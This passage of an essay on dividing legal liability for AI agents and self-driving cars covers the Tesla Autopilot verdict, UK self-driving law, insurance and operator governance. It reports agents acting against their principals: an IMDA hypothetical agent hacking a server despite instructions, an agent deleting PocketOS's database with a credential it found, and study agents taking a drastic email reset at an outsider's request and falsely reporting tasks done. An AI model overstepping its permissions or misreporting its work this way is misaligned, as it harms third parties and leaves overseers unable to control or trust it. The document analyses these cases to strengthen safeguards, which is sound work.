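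McGee settled with Angulo and Benavides' family before the trial. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly responsible, assigning 33% of the fault to Tesla and 67% to McGee, according to Particle News.

| | Share of fault | Share of the compensation | Punitive damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGee | 67% | About $86 million (he had already settled) | None |
| Tesla | 33% | $42.6 million | $200 million |

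The jury valued the losses at about $129 million, and Tesla must pay only its share of that. Most of the $243 million it owes is punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer.

Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that the jury decided Tesla's design and rollout of Autopilot had helped make drivers inattentive. Tesla argues that the driver, McGee, was solely at fault and that he had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator. McGee's recklessness was the more immediate cause, but a company that sells a system requiring constant attention, especially under the name Autopilot, should expect some drivers to trust it too much.

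Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce supported the appeal, arguing that the verdict could stifle innovation (Kang, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*, 2026). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to cancel the verdict or limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技 (*Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡*, 2026). If that limit were applied to Tesla's share of the compensation, the total Tesla owes would fall to about $170 million.

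The case was still open on 9 November 2026, when Curley reported on Tesla's latest filing in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*. Even if the appeals court upholds the verdict, it won't make one-third the standard share for manufacturers, because another jury could weigh a different driver's conduct differently.

Britain is trying to prevent this kind of misunderstanding before the sale. The 2024 Act lets the government reserve certain marketing terms for authorised self-driving vehicles, and the government's regulations on these terms take effect on 7 January 2027 (Simmons & Simmons, *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*).

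### What has to happen before responsibility moves

Under the UK scheme, responsibility moves from the driver only after the government decides that the car can drive safely without supervision in specified conditions. A named company must also take on continuing duties for the driving, and there must be rules for any handover to a person. A better driving system doesn't meet these requirements by itself. If Tesla halved Autopilot's error rate, a driver who had to supervise it would still have no immunity.

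Capability still matters, since a poor system can't pass the test. But the driver stops being responsible because the law lets her stop watching. It would be unfair to let her read her email and then prosecute her for missing what the car did.

Manufacturers have a reason to accept responsibility, because many people would pay more for a car they don't have to watch. Suppliers of AI agents already advertise products that need little supervision, but some of their terms make the customer solely responsible for mistakes.

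### Could the same scheme work for software agents?

A scheme like this could plausibly work for the invented refund agent. A regulator could authorise it to handle refunds of up to £100 on orders from the past 60 days, with ordinary software enforcing both limits. Testers could compare its decisions with those of a careful and competent clerk. They would need to include cases with unusual promotions and dishonest customers, and test again when the supplier changed the model.

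Safe conditions are much harder to define for a general-purpose agent than for a car. A car always has roughly the same job, while an agent that finds a password can enter systems it was never meant to use. An authorisation for the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database would have to cover every system the agent could reach, including those its operator didn't know about. Even a long test on routine coding jobs might never have exposed the problem.

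It is also harder to find one company that can answer for everything an AI agent does. A carmaker can control the sensors, the software and the updates, but with the refund agent, the developer, the supplier and the retailer each control only a part. The supplier could accept responsibility for a fixed version of the agent, but it would reasonably want to approve any changes the retailer made.

Handover may be easier for some agents than for cars. The refund agent can hold a payment until the next morning without much harm, whereas a car on a motorway has only seconds. But an agent halfway through moving a database may have no safe place to stop. The clerk's one minute per request would hardly count as "long enough" under the Act. Neither a car nor an agent will request a handover for a problem it hasn't detected. Under the UK scheme, the user-in-charge isn't guilty of an offence if the car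 fails to make the request for that reason. If the agent pays the wrong customer without asking, the clerk has no such statutory protection, even though she never saw the case.

Vehicle law would offer the retailer less relief than it might hope for, because the immunity protects the person who no longer has to watch, and at the retailer that is the clerk. The retailer is more like the business that sent out the lorry with mud on its sensor.

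## Dividing a loss among several parties

No single company is responsible for the hypothetical refund agent, so its developer, its supplier and the retailer may each be partly at fault for the same mistake.

Suppose the agent misreads a fraud alert one weekend and reports 400 payment cards as stolen. The cards belong to people who have never dealt with the retailer. Their banks block the cards, and the cardholders lose £250 each, or £100,000 in total. If a court finds the developer, the supplier and the retailer all liable, which it might well not do for purely financial losses, it then has to decide what each should pay.

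### Grounds for a larger or smaller share

IMDA's working group thought that responsibility should generally depend on each party's control, access to information and closeness to end users, and that it also matters whether the parties bearing the risk are the ones that benefit. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, even if that party did nothing wrong. Ability to pay matters too, because a judgment against a company with no money is worth very little.

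| Ground | Who should pay more in the invented case | What changes as the agent improves |
|---|---|---|
| Control | All three, since each controlled a part | The model and the loop choose more of the steps, but the retailer still sets the permissions |
| Knowledge | The supplier, if it knew its checker missed such errors | The retailer gains a longer record, though a new model makes some of it out of date |
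| Benefit | The retailer, which saves on wages | The savings grow with volume, and a supplier that charges per refund also gains |
| Cheapest prevention | The supplier, if one fixed rule would have stopped the reports | Automatic checks become better value than having the clerk review each action |
| Ability to pay or insure | Probably the developer | More businesses rely on the same model, so their losses may arrive together and be harder to insure |

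These grounds conflict in the invented case. The supplier could have prevented the false reports at almost no cost by adding a rule against reporting any card that isn't in the retailer's own orders, but it may be a small company with little money. The developer could easily pay £100,000, but it knew nothing about the retailer's fraud alerts.

Increasing the developer's share just because the developer is rich would be a mistake, because the retailer and the supplier would have less reason to be careful if someone else paid for their errors. How much a party benefits is also an unreliable guide, since a hospital that runs an agent at a loss can still be careless with it. It seems better to base the final shares on control, knowledge and how cheaply each party could have prevented the loss, and to use ability to pay only to decide who compensates the victims first.

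If the law divides liability wrongly, the companies involved can partly correct the division by contract. The Institute for Law & AI (2025), in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argues that AI companies are often best placed to find cost-effective precautions. It would still let developers, intermediary companies and users reallocate liability by agreement, except for harm to third parties, who have had no chance to negotiate.

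### IMDA's hypothetical assistant

IMDA's discussion paper tests these ideas on a personal assistant agent that Alice gets from Company Y. She gives the agent a payment card with a spending limit and a link to a document with her contact details. Company Z hosts the document. Each time Alice sets a new task, she tells the agent to ask her before doing anything sensitive or high-impact.

One day she asks it to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. Z's service is down for maintenance at that time, so the agent can't open the document. It hacks into Z's servers, which causes more downtime and makes other people's documents public. Some of these people then lose money to identity theft. In its written reasoning, the agent had classed the hack as a high-impact action but noted that Alice was asleep and the class might fill up. (The Australian fitness-class incident a few months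 later was similar.)

The model's developer controlled its training. It could reasonably have trained the model to follow instructions and not to break into computers. It could also have told Company Y how well that training worked, including how often the model asks for confirmation when it should. The developer couldn't have known about Alice's document.

A separate tool provider supplied the software that clicks and types in the browser. The tool worked correctly, because it carried out the actions the model chose. The provider might have blocked websites known to be harmful, but whether that would have helped depends on how the agent got in.

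Company Y probably bears the most responsibility. It chose the tools and wrote the standing instructions, and it could have tested what the agent did when it was blocked. In its terms, Y warned that the agent might take unexpected actions and made users responsible for all of them, but Alice couldn't have learned from that warning which tasks were dangerous. IMDA lists features for human oversight among the steps Y could have taken. If the only such safeguard was a sentence Alice typed, Y wasn't very careful, because a model can fail to follow it. Y could have had its software hold certain actions until she approved them. Y might reply that a general assistant has to use websites nobody listed in advance, and that software can't easily identify high-impact actions.

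The group suggested judging Alice by the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user". She limited the card and repeated her instruction every time, so it's hard to see what else she should have done. Staying up to watch the agent would have taken about as much effort as booking the class herself.

Z's outage helped cause the hack, but its contract allowed for maintenance and its security met industry standards. The group asked whether companies like Z should also take precautions aimed at agents, such as puzzles that only people can solve. Courts may come to expect such precautions as agents become more common. If its security had been poor, Z might have recovered less for its own loss and owed money to the people whose data leaked.

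Those people had chosen only where to keep their documents. The identity thieves deserve more blame than anyone, but their victims are unlikely to find them. IMDA's paper doesn't discuss the thieves.

The group considered the possibility that everyone in the chain had taken reasonable care. This is plausible because such care makes an accident less likely without ruling it out. Suppose, using invented figures, that two million people use such an assistant, each one's agent meets an obstacle like this once a month, and all the safeguards fail together once in ten million such encounters. There would still be two or three break-ins a year. A better model might fail less often, but Y would probably sell it to more people, who would use it for harder tasks. Probably no one tested this exact combination of model, tools, document and outage, either.

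### Negligence, strict liability and the options between them

If everyone took care, the main question is whether Z and the people whose data leaked should bear the loss themselves.

| Rule | What the victims must prove | Who bears the loss if everyone took care |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A duty of care, carelessness and a foreseeable loss that it caused | The victims |
| Strict liability | That the agent caused the loss and, in some versions, that it was defective | The companies the law names |
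| Limited strict liability | The same, for the uses or losses covered | The companies up to the limit, and the victims beyond it |
| Presumption of fault | Enough facts to trigger the presumption | The victims, if the companies can prove they took care |

A presumption of fault helps victims when a company has the evidence and they don't. It is much less useful when nobody was at fault, because a careful company with good records can rebut it.

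Under strict liability, the developer, the supplier and the operator could share liability, and victims could claim against any of them. The companies would then divide the cost among themselves in contribution proceedings. IMDA's group worried that these proceedings would be slow because they would involve complex technical evidence. It suggested that the law could name one company to pay first, much as insurers pay first for self-driving cars in Britain.

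One objection to strict liability is that nobody knows how large the losses could be. A company might keep a useful agent off the market because a single failure could harm thousands of strangers. Some members of the group compared agents to the reservoir in *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), which burst and flooded a neighbour's mine. That case made landowners liable for damage caused by dangerous things that escape from their land, even if the landowners weren't careless. Other members didn't want to class agents as dangerous. That makes sense for an agent that handles refunds, but less sense for one that can hack into a cloud provider.

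The group's compromise is to limit strict liability to certain high-risk uses, to consumer products or to a maximum sum. In the invented case, a £60,000 cap would leave the cardholders £40,000 short. The law could also limit liability by the number of "hops" between the agent and the victim. If Z is one hop away and the people whose data leaked are two hops away, a one-hop limit would compensate Z but not those people, who are least able to bear the loss.

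The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has drafted a model law for US states that would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable, but only for catastrophic harm (*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, 2026). The institute argues that no victim, operator or insurer could absorb losses of that size. If that's right, a developer may not be able to either, so strict liability might do more to prevent catastrophes than to compensate victims.

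Strict liability might also create moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the cost. Alice, for example, might stop giving her agent careful instructions. And a company that had spent heavily on testing would be liable on the same terms as one that hadn't. Some members replied that careful companies still chose to sell or run something they knew was unpredictable. A company that tests its agent well should also have fewer accidents to pay for, and a court can give it a smaller share of the loss in contribution proceedings. A court could also reduce a user's compensation if her carelessness contributed to her loss.

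These replies are fairly convincing for harm to strangers, who can't inspect the agent or negotiate with anyone. There is a good case for limited strict liability to them, with negligence and contract law governing what the companies owe one another.

### When one company can't pay

Suppose the court assigns 20% of the £100,000 loss to the developer for the model's tendency to misread alerts, 30% to the supplier for leaving out the simple rule, and 50% to the retailer for not supervising the agent when it reported cards. English courts set these percentages by judging what contribution is just and equitable given each party's responsibility for the damage, not by applying a formula. Suppose the supplier then turns out to be insolvent and can't pay anything.

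| | Developer pays | Supplier pays | Retailer pays | Cardholders go without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone can pay | £20,000 | £30,000 | £50,000 | £0 |
| The retailer covers the missing share alone | £20,000 | £0 | £80,000 | £0 |
| The others cover it in proportion to their shares | About £28,600 | £0 | About £71,400 | £0 |
| Each company owes only its own share | £20,000 | £0 | £50,000 | £30,000 |

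The retailer could end up paying £80,000 if the cardholders recovered the full £100,000 from it and it could reclaim only the developer's £20,000. If the two solvent companies instead cover the missing £30,000 in proportion to their shares, the retailer pays 50/(50 + 20), or five-sevenths, of the total, which is about £71,400.

Spreading the missing share is usually fairer, since neither company caused the insolvency. But the retailer chose the supplier and could have checked its finances or insurance. If the retailer's contract requires it to reimburse the developer for such claims, it will pay the whole £100,000 either way.

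Joint and several liability lets the cardholders claim the full amount from any one of the companies. In the Florida case, by contrast, Tesla had to pay only its own share of the compensation. The Future of Life Institute's other model law, which Tsalidis (2026) sets out in *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would treat the most powerful AI models as products and authorise joint and several liability across the chain of companies.

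Developers can object that a company with 20% of the responsibility might have to pay the whole loss because it is the only one with money. That is harsh, but when each company owes only its own share, the cardholders, who had no responsibility, lose £30,000.

### What insurers cover

Insurance could pay the missing £30,000 if the supplier had a policy that covered what its agent did. General business policies are becoming less likely to do so. In January 2026, the body that writes many of the American insurance industry's standard policy terms introduced exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that a lawyer who works on coverage disputes has seen insurers increasingly apply to use three of them. The law firm Fenwick compares this to cyber risk, which older policies didn't mention before insurers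 began to exclude it and sell separate cover.

The main exclusion removes cover for injury, property damage and certain advertising claims. It may matter little for a refund agent, whose mistakes mostly cause financial losses that general liability policies rarely cover anyway. The retailer would instead claim for those losses on its professional liability (errors and omissions) policy. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the London law firm Stewarts, explains that these policies generally apply only if someone alleges a wrongful act by the operator. Proving that the agent "went rogue" is unlikely to be enough. So if the law made the retailer strictly liable, a careful retailer could owe the cardholders £100,000 and have no cover, because it had done nothing wrong.

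Many policies also exclude intentional acts. An agent's hack can look deliberate, but Stewarts argues that intent is a human state of mind and that insurers shouldn't treat the agent's act as the company's intentional wrongdoing. It is uncertain whether courts will agree.

Cyber insurers have been more accommodating. Several are reviewing their wording, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*, but so far they are mostly clarifying what their policies cover. They are less sure about losses with no intruder, such as when an agent uses access the company gave it. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, makes the same point about PocketOS, whose agent used a valid credential. It also warns that a policy with a $5 million limit might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim.

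The value of a policy can also depend on how the insurer counts the losses. Suppose the retailer must bear the first £1,000 of each event. If the 400 false reports count as one event, the insurer pays £99,000. If they count as 400 events of £250 each, it pays nothing.

Insurers worry most about many customers making the same claim at once. An executive at Aon, an insurance broker, told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 10,000 claims caused by one AI provider's error. A better model could increase this risk by attracting more customers, even if it makes fewer errors for each one.

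Some people want to make liability insurance compulsory. Weil (2026) argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that insurers would judge developers' safety more honestly than auditors the developers choose, because insurers would have their own money at stake. Keith reports that the Congressional Internet Caucus panel discussed a scheme modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which requires American nuclear operators to buy private insurance and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident. The panel noted that AI risks are hard to price because the technology changes quickly and different companies' systems may share the same weaknesses.

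Others doubt that insurance would make AI much safer. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, draw on the record of cyber insurance and argue that making developers pay for all the harm they cause may not be the best way to improve safety. For extreme losses, AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if the disaster happens.

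Compulsory cover would also let insurers influence which agents businesses could run. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that nearly all major oil terminals require tankers to have liability insurance, and that Iran's oil exports plummeted when ships carrying its oil couldn't get it. Similarly, if insurers refused to cover agents that act without approval, a compulsory scheme would effectively ban them. That might be reasonable for an agent that can hack, but it would be an excessive way to prevent a £30,000 shortfall. Requiring only a modest minimum of cover from suppliers whose agents can harm strangers seems more practical.

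### What the court needs to see

To justify shares of 20%, 30% and 50%, the court would need evidence of what each company contributed:

- **Logs** of what the model received and requested, and what the loop then did, would help to separate a fault in the model from a missing check.
- **Version records** for the model, the loop and the instructions would show whether a recent update introduced the fault, and who installed it.
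- **Permission records** would show whether the retailer gave the agent the power to report cards or the supplier switched it on by default.
- **Test results, warnings and complaints** would help to show who knew about the problem.

If the log showed that the retailer had reported the problem a month earlier and the supplier had ignored it, their shares of the loss might well swap. Companies may be reluctant to produce these records. National Law Review's *Rogue AI* advises them to treat their safeguards and testing documents as future exhibits in court.

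Evidence like this is easy to lose. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026) describes two weeks in which 20 researchers tried to make agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts and almost unlimited control of their own virtual machines. They ran on OpenClaw, an open-source system that keeps an agent's instructions and memory in files the agent can edit. The researchers upgraded OpenClaw partway through. Anyone who read those files a month later might not have seen the versions the agent had used. An operator should therefore keep its logs and dated copies of the instructions where the agent can't change them.

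Agents in the study sometimes reported that they had finished a task when they hadn't. So the log should record what each tool returned, as well as the agent's summary of it.

A model's stated reasoning is weak proof too. In IMDA's hypothetical, the agent wrote that it would have asked Alice if she had been awake. If that were accurate, it would help her case, because a more careful instruction from her would probably have made no difference. But, like the PocketOS agent's apology, this reasoning may not reflect what led to the action. It can still be a useful clue, and IMDA cites work by METR suggesting that it may be highly informative even when it isn't entirely faithful.

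A better test would be to run the same version of the agent many times in a copy of the situation, varying the wording of Alice's instruction. If the agent hacked Z about as often regardless of the wording, her wording probably didn't cause the hack. This test only works if someone has kept that version of the agent. For a small claim, hiring experts to run it could cost more than the loss.

### When an outsider instructs the agent

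The first case in *Agents of Chaos* shows how hard it is to divide responsibility when the person giving instructions has no authority over the agent. Chris, one of the researchers, owned an agent called Ash. His colleague Natalie asked Ash to keep a made-up password secret, and later to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email. When she kept pressing, it said it could reset the whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. She agreed, and confirmed when Ash checked with her again.

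The reset wiped the email setup on Ash's machine, and Chris had to reinstall it by hand. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but Chris could still see the email on the provider's website.

Shapira and colleagues ask whether the fault lies with Natalie, Chris, the makers of OpenClaw, the developer of the model or the agent itself, and leave the question open. Natalie was taking part in a study that invited people to break the agents. If this had been a real attack, she would deserve most of the blame, because she approved a drastic step on someone else's account. An innocent outsider would deserve much less. For example, a customer who asks the hypothetical refund agent to delete her messages has no reason to expect it to destroy the retailer's mailbox.

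Chris's share of the responsibility depends on the access he allowed. Shapira and colleagues suggest that the framework's developers gave the agent unrestricted access to its machine, but the research team also lists this access among its own choices in setting up the study. If the team did choose it, the responsibility is mostly theirs. Anyone can download Ash's model, Kimi K2.5, so its developer couldn't monitor or stop this use, but could still have trained the model to be harder to persuade.

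*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) would put final responsibility on the agent's owner and its user. Burgess argues that whoever receives something can always refuse it. The company that builds the agent doesn't have to act on the model's reply, and the user doesn't have to use the agent. Each party does make its own choices, and Burgess accepts that negligence elsewhere can change how responsibility is divided. But people can only refuse a risk they know about, and his principle also works badly for the 400 cardholders, who never accepted anything.

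Ash asked for approval before the reset, but from the wrong person. A better model might have noticed this, and some agents in the study refused suspicious requests. Two agents running on a different model, Claude Opus 4.6, rejected an email from a researcher who claimed to be their real owner and said an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. But they then checked his story by asking one of the accounts he said the impostor controlled. Shapira and colleagues think this weakness is inherent to language models because they receive instructions and other information as the same kind of text and can't reliably tell who has authority.

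Ordinary software in the control loop could have refused any reset that didn't come from Chris's own login, however persuasive Natalie was. The supplier should offer such a check, and the operator should switch it on. The study looked for single examples of failure, so it can't show how often outsiders succeed. But an operator that gives an agent a public email address should expect some outsiders to try.

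If a fraudster talked the retailer's agent into reporting those 400 cards, a court might put 80% of the responsibility on him. But if nobody could find him, his £80,000 share would go unpaid, like the insolvent supplier's £30,000. Under joint and several liability, the companies that had left the agent open to him would have to cover his share.

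## What an operator must do before giving an agent more autonomy

An operator should settle who is responsible for an agent's actions before deploying it with a new model, a new control loop or wider permissions. After a loss, the companies involved have reasons to disagree about what each controlled, as they did at PocketOS.

### Who controlled what at PocketOS

The agent deleted the car-rental database on Friday 24 April 2026. The next day, Crane blamed both the supplier, Cursor, and the cloud host, Railway, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Railway gave its side the following Tuesday, when one of its engineers, Abdelwahab, explained how the deletion had gone through in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

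| Party | What it controlled | What it said afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, the operator | Where it stored the credential, what the agent could read, and whether it kept a backup elsewhere | It had followed the suppliers' advice and wouldn't have stored the credential had it known its power |
| Cursor, the supplier | The control loop, the standing instructions, and which commands needed approval | Nothing that reporters had found by the end of that week |
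| Anthropic, the developer | How the model was trained to act when blocked or unsure | The same |
| Railway, the cloud host | What each credential allowed, how clearly it said so, and whether a deletion took effect at once | It had recovered the data and would now delay all deletions by 48 hours |

Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had commented, though either may have done so later. Crane wrote that he would deal with the model's part in the incident separately.

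Crane and Railway disagree about the credential. Crane says every Railway credential gave full power over everything. According to Abdelwahab, Railway already offered credentials limited to one project or one environment, such as the test copy the agent was working in, but PocketOS had created one that covered its whole account. He accepts that Railway's process for creating credentials didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave more access than the job needed. But as he describes them, the narrower credentials mostly limit where they work, not what they can do there, so one created to manage domains on the live system might still have been able to delete the live data.

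They also describe the agent's access differently. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, blamed a "rogue customer AI" that had been "granted" a credential with full permissions (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). When critics said that PocketOS had given the agent too much access, Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it" (Information Age, *Gone in 9 seconds*). Both descriptions are fair, but either way an operator should assume that an agent has every password stored in a file it can read.

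Railway seems most at fault for the speed of the deletion. Its dashboard already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API deleted the data immediately. PocketOS is more responsible for relying on backups that Railway's documentation said would be deleted with the volume. Its own most recent backup was three months old. Railway turned out to have separate disaster backups. Crane waited more than 30 hours for an answer, but Cooper says his team restored the data within 30 minutes of connecting with him.

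Crane was using Anthropic's flagship model, with explicit safety rules in the project's instructions, but he expected people to tell him he should have used a better model.

### Recording and retesting the change

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) covers most of what an operator should check before an upgrade. It is guidance, not law, and version 1.5 draws on feedback from more than 60 companies. Put in order, the review looks like this:

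1. Record what changed.
2. Retest the agent on the operator's own tasks.
3. Reset its permissions and spending limits.
4. Decide which actions still need approval.
5. Name an owner and someone who can stop the agent.
6. Release it in stages.
7. Set the conditions for withdrawing it.

The hypothetical retailer should record its new model, its new loop and the agent's wider permissions as three separate changes and, if possible, make them one at a time. If it still requires the clerk's approval for the first few weeks after switching models, it can find out how good the new model is before relying on it.

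IMDA suggests a light review for minor changes, such as refining the agent's instructions, and a full review for a new model or more autonomy. That is a sensible default, but adding one sentence to the instructions can matter more than changing the model. For example, adding "cut refund costs by 15%" could change which customers get their money back. It would be safer to base the level of review on the harm a change could do.

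Some changes come from the supplier. PwC Singapore's AI team watches for changes to the models the firm uses, so that individual users don't have to. The retailer should ask its supplier for notice of each new model and the right to keep the old one until it has finished testing.

For the tests, clerks should decide a set of real requests without seeing the agent's answers, and the retailer should then run both versions of the agent on the same requests. The set should include some awkward requests. In the earlier invented example, the agent wrongly refused 5% of returns made after the legal time limit but within the retailer's longer one. A test on 100 such requests has a 99% chance of exposing the problem. A test on 100 random requests has only about a 5% chance, because about one request in a hundred is of this kind.

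The retailer may then be able to fix the problem without changing the model. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, had an agent that filled in security questionnaires and sometimes relied on expired documents. The company recorded each document's version and expiry date, and used ordinary software to show the agent only current ones. The retailer could do the same with its promotions and returns periods.

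### Permissions, spending limits and approvals

IMDA prefers limits enforced by ordinary software over instructions that a model might ignore, and Crane reached the same view after the deletion. IMDA also recommends that each agent have its own identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. Tying it to a supervising agent seems too weak unless someone is responsible for that agent.

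Terminal 3, a data-privacy company, sets new limits every time its payroll agent runs. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that lists the employee records the agent may use and caps the total bank transfer. Hardware blocks anything outside those limits.

The invented retailer could similarly cap each refund at the price the customer paid, and cap the total refunded each day. The daily cap would stop a runaway series of payments, but it wouldn't help sixty customers who were wrongly refused refunds, because the retailer pays out nothing when it refuses one. The retailer also needs an alert for a sudden rise in refusals.

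The operator should also search for stored credentials that the agent could find, remove them, and then try some forbidden actions in a test copy to see whether the limits hold. This test might have warned PocketOS, but only if someone had tried that particular credential. Even without the test, a backup with another company would have protected the data.

The operator must next decide which actions need approval. Dayos, a business software company, scored each type of IT request on how much damage a mistake could do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer decides. The agent doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

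Following the same approach, the retailer could let its agent send small refunds to the card that paid for the goods. Large refunds and refusals under a new promotion would go to the clerk. The fraud team would still report stolen cards, and the agent would have no tool for doing so. The rules should send the clerk no more requests than she can decide properly, about 84 a day at five minutes each.

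To check that approvals still work, IMDA suggests monitoring how quickly people respond and how often they overrule the agent. A clerk who rarely overrules the agent may be rubber-stamping its requests, or the agent may rarely be wrong. The retailer would learn more by adding a few requests it knows are wrong, with their payments disabled, and counting how many the clerk catches.

### Who signs, and for what

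At PwC Singapore, the owner of an agent that drafts internal reports has to confirm that the job suits an agent and that people oversee it properly. A risk team advises on controls, the AI team builds and monitors the agent, and the people who use its drafts check them. A similar division for the invented retailer might look like this:

| Role | Signs for | Doesn't sign for |
|---|---|---|
| Finance director | The volume the agent handles, and enough money for staff and checks | Individual refunds |
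| Head of customer service, the owner | The choice of tasks, an up-to-date returns policy, and the errors the retailer is prepared to accept | Faults the supplier concealed |
| Engineering lead | The record of changes, the test results and working logs | Whether the error rate is acceptable |
| Security lead | The list of everything the agent can reach, and tests of the limits | The returns policy |
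| Duty supervisor | Knowing when and how to stop the agent, and having practised it | Failing to predict a fault |
| Clerk | Decisions she had the time, information and power to make | Cases she never saw |
| Supplier, by contract | Accurate test figures, and notice of new models | How far the retailer relies on the agent |

A duty supervisor should be on shift whenever the agent is running and should be able to stop it without asking the owner. IMDA also recommends blocking an action by default if the person who should approve it can't be reached.

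Actions that finish before anyone can react need approval beforehand or a delay during which someone can undo them. A supervisor could have stopped the agent partway through a morning of wrong refusals, but she couldn't have saved PocketOS's database in nine seconds.

### Releasing and withdrawing the agent

GovTech, the Singapore government's digital agency, introduced two coding agents in October 2025. At first only its own staff could use them, on lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. During that phase, GovTech set up central logging and a list of approved tools. It has since begun extending access to developers in other agencies.

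The hypothetical retailer could start by having the clerk decide 200 requests a day as before, while the new agent records what it would have done. After 15 days, it would have 3,000 comparisons. If they revealed no serious errors, the retailer could be 95% confident that the new agent makes serious errors on fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests, which was the old agent's rate. It could then let the agent handle 2,000 actions a day alone, and later 20,000, as long as independent checks on a sample stayed satisfactory. The trial should include at least one new promotion, because a period without one wouldn't test the agent on the cases it is likely to get wrong.

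Before the release, the retailer should write down when it will withdraw the agent's autonomy, because the savings will be harder to give up afterwards. It might stop the agent immediately if a payment goes to a card that wasn't used to buy the goods, and stop all refusals under a promotion if a second customer proves that the agent misread it. The retailer should also return the agent to the first stage whenever it changes the model.

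An operator can realistically withdraw an agent only if something else can do its work. If clerks took five minutes per action, the retailer would need more than 230 of them to handle 20,000 actions a day. It could instead keep the old version available, restrict the new one to simple refunds, and hold other requests until staff could deal with them. IMDA warns that staff may forget how to do critical work by hand, so some of them should keep handling ordinary refunds.

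### Singapore's guidance, UK finance and open-source projects

IMDA mostly spreads responsibility across teams, while UK financial regulation also makes particular people answerable. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager has a written statement of her responsibilities. When her firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can penalise her if it proves that she didn't take the steps that could reasonably be expected of someone in her position.

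This works best when she can understand and control what happens in her area. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that agents make both harder, partly because developers and suppliers often know about risks that they don't pass on. (Microsoft helped fund their research.) The Mills Review, for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, recognises that regulators may struggle to identify who was responsible in practice for an agent's decision. But a manager can still choose which tasks to delegate, what tests to require and when to stop. An upgrade review would be good evidence of whether she took reasonable steps.

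Some open-source software projects make a person responsible for each contribution. LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building programs, lets contributors use AI, but they must review its output before asking anyone else to review it. Contributors count as the authors and must be able to answer questions about the work. LLVM also bans agents that act in its online spaces without human approval. The maintainers of Matplotlib, a charting library, similarly want a person who understands each change. In February 2026, one of them, a volunteer named Scott Shambaugh, rejected code from an agent, and the agent published a blog post attacking him. The maintainers didn't know who was running the agent.

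LLVM's rule protects volunteers from reviewing code that its contributor hasn't read. Nobody at the hypothetical retailer could read through 20,000 agent actions a day, but someone could take responsibility for each new version of the agent, as an LLVM contributor does for a piece of code.

### The inner and outer loops

Osmani (2026) proposes much the same for software teams in *Own the Outer Loop*. In his scheme, agents run the inner loop: they investigate a problem, write a solution, test it and try again. Engineers own the outer loop, where they set the constraints, choose how much of the output to sample, keep the records and decide whether the work goes into use. An engineer doesn't have to watch every step, but she must be able to explain why she accepted the result and what she'll do if it is wrong.

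A refund takes effect as soon as the agent sends it, so the retailer's outer loop has to cover versions of the agent, its limits and samples of its past decisions. The head of customer service would be responsible for how the agent handles late returns without having seen most of them.

Osmani recognises that owners may lose the understanding they need. He cites a randomised trial by Anthropic in which engineers who wrote code with AI scored 50% on a test of how well they understood it, while those who wrote it without AI scored 67%. An owner who hasn't handled a refund herself for two years may likewise sign off on whatever the test report recommends.

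### Will the named owner become a scapegoat?

An operator that names an owner for an agent could simply be deciding in advance whom to blame. Reed and colleagues argue that putting the whole regulatory burden on one company in the supply chain would be unfair, because that company would have to answer for things it didn't know about or control. Putting all the responsibility on one manager within a company would be unfair for the same reason. For example, a retailer could make its head of customer service responsible for the agent, give her no say in the launch date, and dismiss her when something goes wrong.

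This is a good reason to make sure that whoever signs for a decision has the power to make it. The owner should be able to refuse the upgrade without risking her job. If she asks for five clerks and the finance director pays for one, the record should show her request and his decision. The reasonable-steps test in UK finance also helps, because a bad outcome alone isn't enough to penalise a senior manager.

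None of this would stop a company from unfairly blaming the manager in public. But leaving her role empty wouldn't protect junior staff, since the clerk's name would still be in the log. The manager had the power to refuse the upgrade, so it is at least fairer to question her than the clerk.

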